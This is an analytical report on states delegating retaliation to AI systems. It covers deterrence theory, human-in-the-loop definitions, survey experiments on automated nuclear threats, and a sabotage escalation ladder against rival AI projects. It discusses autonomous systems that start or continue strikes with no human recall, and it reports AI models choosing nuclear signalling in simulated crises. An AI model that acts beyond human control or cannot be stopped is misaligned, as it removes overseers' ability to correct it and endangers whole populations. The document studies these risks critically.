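# AI systems with authority to retaliate, and the risk of losing control of them

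## What it means to give an AI the authority to retaliate

A state that fears attack usually tries to deter it by threatening to retaliate. Ordinarily, a president or general must decide whether to carry out the threat once the attack has come. Automated retaliation removes that decision. A system starts the response by itself when certain conditions hold, and the government tells its rivals this in advance. The best-known example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built so that its missiles could launch even if its leaders were dead. North Korea has put a similar threat into law. *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026) reports that, under a 2022 statute, the country's nuclear weapons launch automatically the moment their command and control is in danger, though "automatically" could mean by machine or by officers with standing orders. *North Korea's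 Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) reports that the country has since written command-and-control protocols into its constitution.

With artificial intelligence, a state could give machines control of drone fleets and hacking programs as well as missiles, and let them judge who attacked and how hard to strike back instead of just responding to a simple trigger. Armed forces are already organising around such machines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Pentagon was working to internal deadlines for the new command.

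In a hypothetical case, a country of nine million people shares a river border with a much larger neighbour. Its president announces that one AI system now controls 30,000 long-range drones, several missile batteries and a set of cyber agents (AI programs that break into computer networks). If any country invades, the system will strike that country's air bases, fuel depots and power grid without approval from the president, the cabinet or any general.

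### The vocabulary of threats

The president is practising coercion, which means using threats to influence another government's choices. Coercion is a kind of bargaining, and it works only if the other side decides to go along. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, observes that soldiers tend to dislike this idea because they expect to fight an enemy, not to need its cooperation.

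War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a discussion from the US Army War College, divides coercion into deterrence and compellence. Deterrence prevents an action, such as the neighbour's troops crossing the river. Compellence uses a threat to make someone act or undo something already done, as when the president demands that the neighbour withdraw by noon on Friday from a town it has seized on the near bank. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that deterrence has failed once anyone uses force, whereas a state trying to compel another may use limited force along the way. Lonergan also notes that Western strategists tend to separate the two this neatly, while Russian strategists see more of a continuum.

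Compellence needs a deadline. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* illustrate this with Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations during the Cuban missile crisis, who told the Soviets he would wait for an answer until hell froze over. This was bad strategy, because the Soviets could have stalled until their missiles were ready to fire. An AI system meant to deter an invasion has to recognise that troops have crossed a border, while one meant to compel a withdrawal also has to track the deadline and judge whether the other side has complied, when the withdrawal may be partial, slow or faked.

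A deterrent threat can work by denial or by punishment. Under denial, a neighbour may not invade because it expects drones to sink its landing craft in mid-river and make the invasion fail. The president has instead threatened punishment, with drones that would burn fuel depots 600 kilometres behind the border. These strikes would do little to stop the landing craft, but they would inflict damage in return for the invasion.

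The threat's credibility is how likely the neighbour thinks it is to be carried out. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, separates threats that nobody doubts from threats that a government must work to make believable, and puts the dividing line roughly at the national border. Hardly anyone doubts that a country will defend its own soil, but a promise to fight beyond it at terrible risk is harder to believe. By that measure, the neighbour will expect a battle at the river. It may well not expect strikes deep in its own territory, because it could answer those with something far worse, and the president might reconsider when the moment came. Delegating the decision to an AI is an attempt to remove the president's chance to reconsider.

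Pre-delegation means giving a subordinate advance authority to use force, and people have tried it with other people. Schelling describes proposals, aired in the 1964 US presidential campaign, to give theatre commanders authority over nuclear weapons in peacetime. Part of the motive was to replace civilian hesitation with military boldness, or at least to make the enemy think so. The president in the invented case has pre-delegated to software.

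To work, a threat needs assurance as well as credibility. Assurance is the target's confidence that it will not be punished if it complies. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the pain has to appear contingent on the victim's behaviour. If the neighbour's generals suspect that the drones might mistake a river exercise for an invasion, staying at home no longer protects them, and attacking the drone bases first begins to look prudent. Lonergan thinks autonomy may raise credibility, provided a state can show its rival that the capability is real. But it may ruin assurance if nobody can easily reverse the decision, or even if the rival isn't sure that anybody can.

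Much then depends on the red line, the act that would trigger the threatened punishment. The president said "invades". A patrol lost in fog presumably does not count as an invasion, while three armoured divisions do. Soldiers without insignia, a drone swarm with no troops behind it and a cyberattack on the grid are harder to classify. A human government can leave such cases vague and decide later, but a system that will not consult anyone must be given an answer beforehand or decide for itself.

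The neighbour might also try to destroy the drones and kill the president in its first strike. In nuclear strategy, second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. It underpins strategic stability, in which no rival feels pressure to strike first. The invented country wants a conventional version, with hidden launchers and software that still works if the cabinet is dead.

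### Five powers that a state can hand over

A president who gives an AI the authority to retaliate could be handing over as many as five powers: detecting that an attack has happened, naming the attacker, issuing the threat, starting the response, and ending it. Past and present arrangements divide these powers in many different ways.

| Arrangement | Detects | Names the attacker | Issues the threat | Starts | Ends |
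|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-warning satellites | machine | people | people | people | people |
| Contact mine at sea | device | nobody | people, if they announce the minefield | device | nobody, until someone clears it |
| Ship's defensive gun on automatic | machine | nobody | nobody | machine | crew |
| AI that only sends warnings to a rival | people | people | machine | people | people |
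| The invented president's system | machine | machine | president | machine | not stated |

Identifying the attacker can matter more than detecting the attack. A mine explodes without identifying who set it off, but a system that retaliates against a country's power grid has to choose which country to strike. A government can avoid the need to investigate by deciding in advance whom it will blame. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack, requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union. This policy would also have applied to a launch that the Soviet leaders had not fully intended, and Schelling thought that merely affirming it made it somewhat more likely that one nuclear explosion would set off a full-scale war.

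A government can also threaten automatic retaliation without having the means to carry it out. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". Schelling remarks that Khrushchev may not have had any such rockets at the time.

Legislators, too, can regulate one power and leave others alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would bar AI from any decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. The draft does not ban using AI to pick nuclear targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

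Announcements most easily leave out the power to stop. Ending a single engagement is fairly tractable because a drone can turn back when it reaches the edge of its permitted area. Ending a war means recognising a ceasefire, a surrender, or the discovery of a false trigger, which is a retaliation started although nobody crossed the red line. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A retaliating system that nobody can recall, meaning stop or reverse once it is armed or under way, does not meet that definition, however accurate its weapons are. But if the president keeps a recall code, the neighbour may cross the red line and gamble that the president will use it.

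### In, on and out of the loop

Military writing usually sorts weapons by the place of a human in the "loop" of choosing and attacking targets. The American definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the version of January 2023:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a chosen target still belongs here.
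- With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, but an operator watches and can halt it.
- With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks without further human action.

Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover the president's hacking agents even if the country were the United States. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.

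Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The disagreement is also international. At UN talks that ended in Geneva in March 2026, several states wanted binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" and others did not, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

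Some delegation is old and fairly uncontroversial. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive allowed supervised weapons to select and engage non-human targets to protect crewed ships and bases from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles is a form of short-range denial, and it stops firing once there are no more missiles to intercept.

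The loop labels describe single engagements, though, not the decision to go to war. A president can order a war in person and fight it with weapons that choose every target themselves. Software could also determine that an invasion has begun and release launch orders to human crews, who then pick each target by hand. In that case a machine would have started the war, even though a human was in the loop for every shot.

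Supervision also depends on how long an attack takes. If a drone needs two hours to reach an air base, a president has two hours to call it back, provided the radio link holds. A cyber agent may finish its attack before anyone reads the alert.

### Fixed rules, trained classifiers and agents

"The system decides" can describe very different machines.

A fixed rule is a written list of conditions. One such rule might be to launch if sensors at three or more crossings register armoured vehicles and the defence ministry has not answered for thirty minutes. Engineers can read the rule and test each branch, and a government could even publish it so that the neighbour knows exactly what to avoid. But the rule applies mechanically, so a convoy of tractors that the sensors mistake for armoured vehicles might trigger a launch during a power cut at the ministry.

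Instead of following such a list, a trained classifier learns statistical patterns from many examples. It then gives each new situation a score, say a 93 per cent likelihood that this is an invasion. Somebody must choose the score that triggers a missile launch. With a threshold of 99 per cent, the system may fail to respond to a real attack, but lowering the threshold to 80 makes false triggers more likely. Invasions are rare, so the training examples will be few, or simulated. The boundary between "exercise" and "invasion" depends on millions of learned numbers, and neither side can find it in advance by inspecting them. Lonergan counts this opacity among the things that confound deterrence, since a rival has to assess both capability and intent.

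An AI agent plans how to reach a goal. If the goal is to make any invader lose more than it gains, the agent may choose targets, hold some drones back, send a warning, disable a railway network and revise the plan when the first strikes miss. An agent could in principle hold all five powers. Its main attraction is that it could handle the stray patrol and the unmarked soldiers better than any rule. But its designers cannot list everything it might do, so they rely on what the White House memorandum calls steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. The neighbour, which sees the system only from outside, has to trust that steering too.

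### Advising on war and starting one

Most AI involved in decisions to go to war will probably be used for advice. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could enter the decision to use force. In "automated self-defense", a system determines and carries out a course of action that itself amounts to going to war. In decision support, a system offers predictions or recommendations, and people make the final decision. The paper cites reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have already tested one form of decision support, using AI to predict attacks.

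The president's system is an openly declared case of automated self-defence. Erskine and Miller's own examples are less deliberate. In one, underwater or aerial drones from two navies react to each other until shooting starts. In the other, a system responds automatically to a cyberattack. In either case, a machine might start a war without any government having announced, or perhaps even noticed, that it had given the machine that authority.

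In practice, a system that is only meant to advise can end up deciding. Erskine and Miller point to automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces, and worry that leaders who mistake a system's output for considered judgement will cede responsibility to it. A prime minister with six minutes to decide and a screen that recommends launch may defer to it, but still has the formal right to refuse. The distinction between advising and deciding therefore still matters to the other side. A rival can telephone a prime minister, and can also doubt that the prime minister will launch, which is the weakness the invented president set out to remove.

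### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Much of the debate about AI and deterrence concerns a different threat, in which AI is the target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term "mutual assured AI malfunction", named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any use of the bomb would bring a response in kind. The paper argues that a state racing to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger every other state if it lost control of the result and could dominate them if it kept control. It concludes that rivals have reason to disable the project before it finishes, and that any state making the attempt must expect sabotage, since sabotage is relatively easy.

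Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder for the sabotage. It starts with espionage, followed by covert interference, such as insiders tampering with training data. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physical strikes on the data centre, which they consider probably unnecessary. The last step is broader hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI.

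In mutual assured AI malfunction, governments threaten to attack an AI project, whereas in the president's announcement an AI system attacks an invading country. The saboteurs also act before the harm they fear, not after it as the president's drones do. Most rungs of the ladder are denial, since they make the bid for dominance fail, and only the threats against unrelated assets are plainly punishment. Lonergan doubts that states can deter the development of an AI in this way, because it is hard to make a clear threat about a capability that nobody can yet describe, with no reliable sign that a rival is nearing the crucial point. A demand such as "do not cross the river" is much clearer.

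The two ideas could overlap. A state might delegate the sabotage to an AI agent, telling it to watch foreign data centres and attack any that begins a forbidden training run. Or the large neighbour might decide that the president's system is the sort of destabilising AI project it ought to disable, and send hackers to corrupt it. Whether the system would classify the hack as an invasion would depend on how its red line was defined.

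## Why a threat carried out by a machine may be more believable

The argument for delegating retaliation to a machine begins with a weakness in threats that people have to carry out. It has four steps:

1. Once an attack has happened, retaliating may do the victim more harm than good.
2. The attacker knows this, and so doubts that the victim's leaders will go through with it.
3. A machine set to retaliate does not reconsider when the moment comes.
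4. A government that hands the decision to such a machine therefore makes its threat more credible.

For example, once the large neighbour's divisions had taken the near bank of the river, sending drones to burn fuel depots would not win it back, and the neighbour could respond by destroying the capital. The neighbour's generals may therefore expect the president to hold back the drones and open talks.

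Step 1 is not always true. A government may retaliate to destroy the forces still attacking it, to warn the next aggressor, or out of anger, and an attacker who expects any of these can be deterred without a machine. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argues that a government that would want to fight back anyway only has to make its incentives known. It is much harder to threaten something the government would have no reason to do before or after the event, such as answering a small encroachment with massive nuclear retaliation. Delegation is a remedy for that harder case.

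Step 3 depends on how engineers build the machine. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that a computer takes no account of whether a nuclear strike would be suicidal unless somebody programs it to. An automated launch system therefore goes further than hair-trigger alerts, public promises and delegation to field commanders, which all leave a person to decide whether to fire. This is clearest for a fixed rule, because the engineer can leave the consequences out. It is less clear for an AI agent, since one that can tell an invasion from an exercise may also be able to work out that the strike would be pointless. AI models readily make threats in simulated crises, as King's College London reported in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), but this does not mean they are committed to carrying them out.

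### Schelling on giving up the power to choose

Schelling uses the sale of a house to explain how a commitment can give a buyer bargaining power by removing a choice. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

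Schelling gives other examples. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop forces the other driver to yield, provided the other driver can see that he can't stop. Someone visibly carrying explosives may deter an assault better if he has no control over them than if he has some. Schelling borrows the legal idea of the "last clear chance", the last point at which one party can still prevent an accident. A commitment leaves that chance with the opponent. If nobody on the president's side can stop the drones, only the neighbour's generals can save the fuel depots, and they must act before their troops reach the river.

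The house example also has a loophole, because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A neighbour facing an automated threat would similarly look for whoever could cancel it, perhaps an engineer with a maintenance password or an ally that supplies the satellite link. It could then bribe or threaten them instead of the president.

Schelling observes that the best defence against a threat is to act before it is made, and that disbelief does no good once the other side is committed. So a system that the president switches on in secret deters nobody. Stanley Kubrick based the plot of his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* on this mistake. The Soviet Union has a machine that will end the world automatically, but has not yet told the Americans. Both sides can also commit themselves at the same time. Schelling imagines two bargainers who each sign a binding final offer and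 post it, so that the letters cross and neither can retreat.

Schelling argues that a threat is most credible when carrying it out leaves "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion." After an attack, both sides would rather avoid the punishment, so both can gain by agreeing that the attacker never quite crossed the line. The president and the neighbour's ambassador might decide to call the soldiers on the near bank peacekeepers. A precise rule prevents this, but it may have to depend on something visible and rather arbitrary, such as carrying a weapon rather than using one.

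Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, distrusts such precise rules. No finite number of words can mark the exact boundary of what a government wants to prevent, so an adversary may find a way to do equal harm without breaking the rule. Myerson would instead have the government state general principles and rely on sympathetic outside observers to interpret them.

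Anyone designing an automated retaliator has to choose between a fixed rule and an agent with judgement. A rule that counts armoured vehicles at river crossings is firm, but the neighbour can evade it by sending infantry in buses. An AI agent that can judge what counts as an invasion is harder to evade, but the neighbour can try to persuade it, for instance by flooding it with evidence that the buses are evacuating civilians. Schelling uses the word "casuistry" for arguments that release an opponent from a commitment. An agent with judgement can be argued with in this way, which is roughly what the president hoped to avoid.

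### The threat that leaves something to chance

All this concerns threats of certain punishment, which Schelling treats as the normal kind. A threatener who says only that they *may* retaliate admits that they still have a choice, and the opponent will guess what they will choose. But Schelling also describes "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener does not fully control whether the punishment happens. Schelling puts this threat as "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

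One of the illustrations is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls out a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and promises to slow down only when the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Threatening a deliberate fatal crash would be absurd, but the hitchhiker has good reason to fear an accidental one. The driver shares this risk until the hitchhiker obeys. The hitchhiker has a reason to throw the gun away only because doing so ends the danger.

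The uncertainty has to come from something outside the threatener's control, and Schelling lists accidents, third parties and "imperfection in the machinery of decision" among the possible sources. A government that puts a trained classifier in charge of its missiles may add this uncertainty to its threat without meaning to. The government announces that it will certainly retaliate against an invasion, but neither side can predict exactly which border incidents the classifier will count as one.

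Whether that helps is disputed. An essay in War on the Rocks on nuclear brinkmanship in the age of AI compares future crises to a multiplayer game of chicken, and concludes that the risks cancel out any likely bargaining gain. States may understand how their AI systems will behave in a crisis less well than the driver in Schelling's version of the game understands how the car handles at high speed.

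### Kahn's doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the automatic threat in its most extreme form. He imagined that for perhaps $10 billion the United States could build a device able to kill everyone on Earth, bury it deep underground, and connect it to a computer that received data from sensors across the country. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set off the device without human approval.

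Kahn then judged the machine against six qualities a deterrent should have: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on the first four, and Kahn was willing to assume that good engineering could make accidents rare. He rejected it because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed even once, the machine would automatically kill too many people, and no human could intervene. Kahn also did not think that removing the computer and giving leaders the trigger would save the idea, because no country would want to spend billions to give a few individuals that kind of power over the world.

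This objection would stand even if the machine never misfired, because it concerns what happens after a real attack. A government choosing a deterrent has to consider both how likely it is to fail and what would follow if it did. The objection has less force against the president's drones, which would do far less damage than Kahn's device. But it still applies, because the drones would keep burning depots after the neighbour had offered to withdraw, unless somebody had given the system a way to stop.

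Kahn also sketched a more ambitious version, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". Its computer would closely monitor world affairs. The United States could list acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, and the machine would destroy the world if the Soviet Union committed any of them. An AI retaliator resembles this machine more than the simple bomb-counter, because retaliation depends on the computer's judgement of what a foreign government has done.

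### Kavka on intending what would be wrong to do

In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka examines the morality of such threats. He describes a government that can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending a retaliation that would mostly harm innocent people. The intention would very likely work, and the harm it threatens is similar to or smaller than the harm it would prevent. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill those people for nothing, and the government would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it.

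Many moral traditions hold that it is wrong to intend what one knows it would be wrong to do. Kavka argues that this principle fails in cases of deterrence. Forming the intention to retaliate is right, even though retaliating would be wrong, because the intention will probably save a great many lives and will probably never be carried out.

A rational and morally good leader who knows that retaliating would be wrong cannot sincerely intend to do it, because nobody can intend to do something they are sure they will decide against. To form that intention and protect the country, the leader would have to become a worse person, perhaps by learning to hate the enemy. Kavka concludes that it could then be right for a good person to try to corrupt themselves.

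A leader who arms a machine to retaliate need not intend to kill anyone later, and so may seem to stay good, but arming it is the act that kills if deterrence fails. A person who intends to retaliate might still refuse at the end. A machine with no override removes that chance, so its moral defence has to rest entirely on how likely it is to deter and how rarely it would fire by mistake.

The philosopher David Gauthier disputed Kavka's distinction between intending and acting. In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), he argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to carry it out if deterrence fails. If Gauthier is right, step 1 of the argument for delegation is much weaker. A rational victim would retaliate and a rational attacker would expect it, so a machine would add little. Most strategists agree with Kavka at least in doubting that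 a president would order a pointless massacre just because an earlier policy called for one.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

A simple inequality shows what automation has to change. Let *G* be the attacker's gain from a successful attack and *H* the harm that the punishment would do to it. Let *p* be the probability of punishment if it attacks, and *f* the probability of punishment if it does not. Attacking is then worth *G* − *pH* on average, while staying at home is worth −*fH*. Staying at home is the better choice when

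(*p* − *f*) × *H* > *G*.

Myerson states that a threat's deterrent value is proportional to the probability that the threatener carries it out after a provocation (*p*) minus the probability that it does so without one (*f*). In this report, credibility means *p*, and assurance depends on a low *f*.

Suppose the near bank of the river is worth 10 units to the neighbour and *f* is zero. If the punishment is a nuclear strike that would do 1,000 units of damage, any *p* above 1 per cent deters the neighbour. If the punishment is burned depots and a disabled power grid, which would do 30 units of damage, *p* has to be above one third. If the drones could do only 8 units of damage, even certain punishment would not deter the neighbour.

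Extra credibility is therefore worth most when the punishment is moderate. If its rival reasons in this way, a nuclear power gains nothing over this prize by raising the chance that it will carry out its threat from 5 per cent to 100, because 5 per cent is already enough to deter the rival. A country that threatens drone strikes may gain a lot, because its rival could bear the punishment and so might bet that the country will hesitate.

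Now let *f* rise. The table gives the value that *p* has to exceed when the attacker stands to gain 10.

| Chance of punishment without an attack (*f*) | Needed *p* if the punishment costs 1,000 | Needed *p* if it costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 33% |
| 20% | 21% | 53% |
| 50% | 51% | 83% |
| 70% | 71% | impossible |

A machine that strikes whether or not the neighbour invades has *p* and *f* both equal to 1, so the left side of the inequality is zero and the machine deters nothing. With a punishment of 1,000, the neighbour loses 1,000 by staying at home and 990 by invading to take the near bank, so it is better off invading.

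The inequality compares only invading with staying at home, but the neighbour can also attack the machine. The table therefore makes a high rate of false triggers look more tolerable than it is when the punishment is very large, as with a nuclear threat. If *f* is just 2 per cent and the punishment is a loss of 1,000, staying at home carries an expected loss of 20. The neighbour would rationally give up as much as 20 to be rid of that risk, twice what it hoped to gain from the near bank. A president could satisfy the inequality comfortably and still have given a peaceful neighbour a reason to sabotage the system.

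Schelling looks at the same problem from the threatener's side, and gets a result that tells against making retaliation certain. Suppose a system's chance of going off by mistake grows with its readiness to go off when it should, as a watchdog keener to bite burglars may also bite more postmen. Let the mistaken chance be one fiftieth of *p*. Let the threatener value the other side's compliance at 1, and put its own loss if the punishment happens at 99. Its expected benefit from making the threat is then

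(1 − 0.02*p*) − (0.02*p* × 99) = 1 − 2*p*.

The threat is worth making only if *p*, the chance that it is carried out, is below 50 per cent. Against a neighbour who would lose 30 to gain 10, *p* also has to be above about 34 per cent. A 40 per cent chance meets both conditions, but a machine that is certain to retaliate leaves the threatener worse off than if it had made no threat.

Schelling's answer is a "fractional" threat, in which a lottery decides whether the punishment follows. People are bad at binding themselves to a 40 per cent chance of doing something dreadful. A computer with a random number generator could do it easily, although the target would have to believe the odds. The case for a lottery depends on the watchdog assumption, and would weaken if better sensors could raise *p* without raising *f*.

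The identity of the country making the threat may determine which of the two probabilities is the bigger worry. Myerson suggests that weak countries usually have trouble proving their resolve, since war is so dangerous for them, while strong ones have trouble proving their restraint. A small country on a river might therefore gain from a machine that raises *p*. But if a great power's rivals already fear that it will strike without good cause, the same machine could add to that fear, which is the great power's more serious problem.

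### The Estonia experiments

The best evidence on whether automation makes threats more believable comes from three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz registered their predictions in advance and gave participants a scenario set in 2030. The war between Russia and Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain must defend by treaty. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

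In one version of the scenario, participants were told that Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Putin had announced that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and that a computer would decide. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on.

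Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, which measured the threat's credibility. They said whether Britain should join NATO in crossing it, which measured the threat's effectiveness. They also estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO held back.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
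| Participants | 800 members of the UK public | about 1,060 members of the UK public | 117 members of Parliament |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Wording on who makes the final decision | included | removed | removed |
| Did automation make the threat more credible? | yes, by 12.3 points | yes | no |
| Did it make people less willing to cross the red line? | yes | no significant effect | yes, by about 9 points |
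| Did it raise the perceived risk of accidental use? | yes, by over 13 points | yes | no |

In Study 1, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, against 10.9 per cent of those who read about Putin's personal threat. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, which Schwartz and Horowitz attribute partly to Britain's treaty obligation and partly to a suspicion that Russia was bluffing. They had also expected automation to make people see Russia as more threatening and want higher military spending, but it did neither. One likely reason is that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed those answers close to their limits.

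Study 1 told people that a computer, and not Putin, would make the final decision, which comes close to telling them that step 3 of the argument is true. Schwartz and Horowitz recognised that a real system might well include an override, so in Study 2 they removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin in the other version. People still thought an automated threat was more likely to be carried out. The effect on their willingness to cross the red line pointed the same way as in Study 1 but was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that automation would change their policy was weaker once the scenario left room for a human to step in.

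The members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether a human or a computer made the decision, yet automation made them less willing to cross the red line. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, partly because nobody can bargain with it, and so backed away from the worst outcome. The researchers compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the consequences of being wrong would be so severe. Or the politicians may have thought that voters would forgive a retreat more easily if they could blame it on an unprecedented machine. Neither explanation was tested directly, and only the first implies that automation affects what a target expects to happen, since the second is about having an excuse to retreat.

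In an earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), participants read a vaguer threat before either nuclear one, in which Putin merely warned NATO not to use missiles or aircraft. Among the politicians, the estimated chance of nuclear use was 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after Putin's explicit threat and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. Almost all the increase came from stating the threat openly. The explicit threat also raised the politicians' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automation raised it by a further 0.18. A government that wants more leverage could get most of this effect by making an explicit threat, without automating it.

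The answers about accidents raise a different difficulty. In Study 1, automation raised the public's estimate of *p* by 12.3 points and their estimate of *f* by slightly more, so the gap between the two, which is what deters in Myerson's account, did not widen. According to the inequality, the automated threat should have worked no better than Putin's own, but it worked better. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may itself push a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down ends the danger, as it does for the hitchhiker. But if Russia leaves the system running after NATO backs down, the risk of an accident remains and NATO has gained little.

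The politicians put the risk of accidental use at 26.3 per cent under Putin's control and 28.2 per cent under automation. So by their own estimates, about 70 per cent of the nuclear danger they expected from defending Estonia was danger they would face anyway.

Several features of the design limit how well the results generalize. Putin is using the threat to protect a conquest, whereas the river president wants to prevent one, and people may judge a machine differently when it defends its owner's home territory. The participants were answering a questionnaire, not making a cabinet decision with an ally under attack. The experiments also covered only nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz think the findings may be relevant to conventional threats, but leave the question to future research. By the arithmetic above, a 12-point rise in credibility could matter most for conventional threats.

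### Proving that the machine exists

The argument also requires something not listed in its four steps, which is that the attacker believes the machine exists, is switched on, and won't be overridden. In the experiments, intelligence agencies settled most of this for the participants. A real government would more likely have a disputed assessment and a few intercepted messages. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether the system was on could reduce the effect, and they chose to test both threats in a strong form.

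A later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), explains why other states are likely to doubt a claim to have automated a launch system. If automation brings leverage, a state can try to get that leverage by lying, without running the risks. Outsiders could hardly check the claim, because a state will not share the system's source code for fear that an enemy would find a weakness in it. Leaders also dislike giving up personal control over such large decisions, so the claim sounds unlikely from the start.

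Sharing the code would not settle the matter, because inspectors could read every line and still not know whether the same program was running in the bunker. A live test would show that the drones can launch without a human order, but not that a human order could never stop them. The neighbour needs to verify that there is no recall switch in the president's desk, and the president has good reason to want one, because it would make the system safer even though it would make the threat less believable. Lonergan sees a related obstacle for military AI in general, which is that states usually signal strength by displaying their weapons, and secrecy makes this especially hard when the capability is software.

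Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, takes the point about leaders much further and argues that states will not let computers decide to start wars at all. The argument applies to every form of "tying hands", the political science term for any step that makes it impossible or very damaging to back out of a threat. The book's *Introduction* (Reiter, 2025) argues that a government that has tied its hands may end up in "the wrong war", one it desperately wanted to avoid, so governments keep the option of backing out even when this weakens their threats. They prefer to show they are serious by spending money beforehand, for example on forces or bases, which preserves their choice. A later chapter, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (Reiter, 2025), concludes that no state has ever given a computer the power to start a war, even in the case of the Soviet Perimeter system.

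If Reiter is right, a rival that knows the history should treat any announcement of automated retaliation as a probable bluff. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) also dismisses the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons as a distraction from more realistic threats. But Reiter's evidence comes mostly from the Cold War, when the wrong war could have destroyed a country. Less is at stake in automating a drone strike on fuel depots, so leaders might accept it more readily. Reiter also allows that states sometimes tie their hands, in narrow circumstances and as loosely as they can.

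According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a country's claim that it has automated a threat would be easier to believe if the country fears that a stronger enemy will kill its leaders in a first strike, if it is losing on the battlefield and ready to gamble, or if its ruler distrusts the army more than a computer. Recent progress in AI has also removed most of the doubt about whether such a system is technically possible. Public statements put a leader's reputation behind the claim, private messages to the target can reinforce it, and intelligence from spies or intercepts may confirm it. A state caught lying would have more trouble convincing others the next time.

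They also argue that the target need not be certain that the machine is real, and the arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose the neighbour thinks that a human president would retaliate with a probability of 20 per cent, and that a real machine would always do so. If *q* is the chance that the machine is real, the overall probability of punishment is *q* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*). Suppose also that the neighbour would lose 30 from the punishment and gain 10 from the prize, and that there are no false triggers. Deterrence then requires the probability of punishment to exceed one third, which it does once *q* passes one in six.

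*q* depends on how many other governments make the same claim. If bluffing is easy and only one claimant in ten has built the machine, a sensible neighbour starts from *q* = 10 per cent, puts the chance of punishment at 28 per cent, and invades. A president with a real machine needs evidence that a bluffer could not produce. The most convincing evidence would be the design details and the lack of an override, which no government wants to show.

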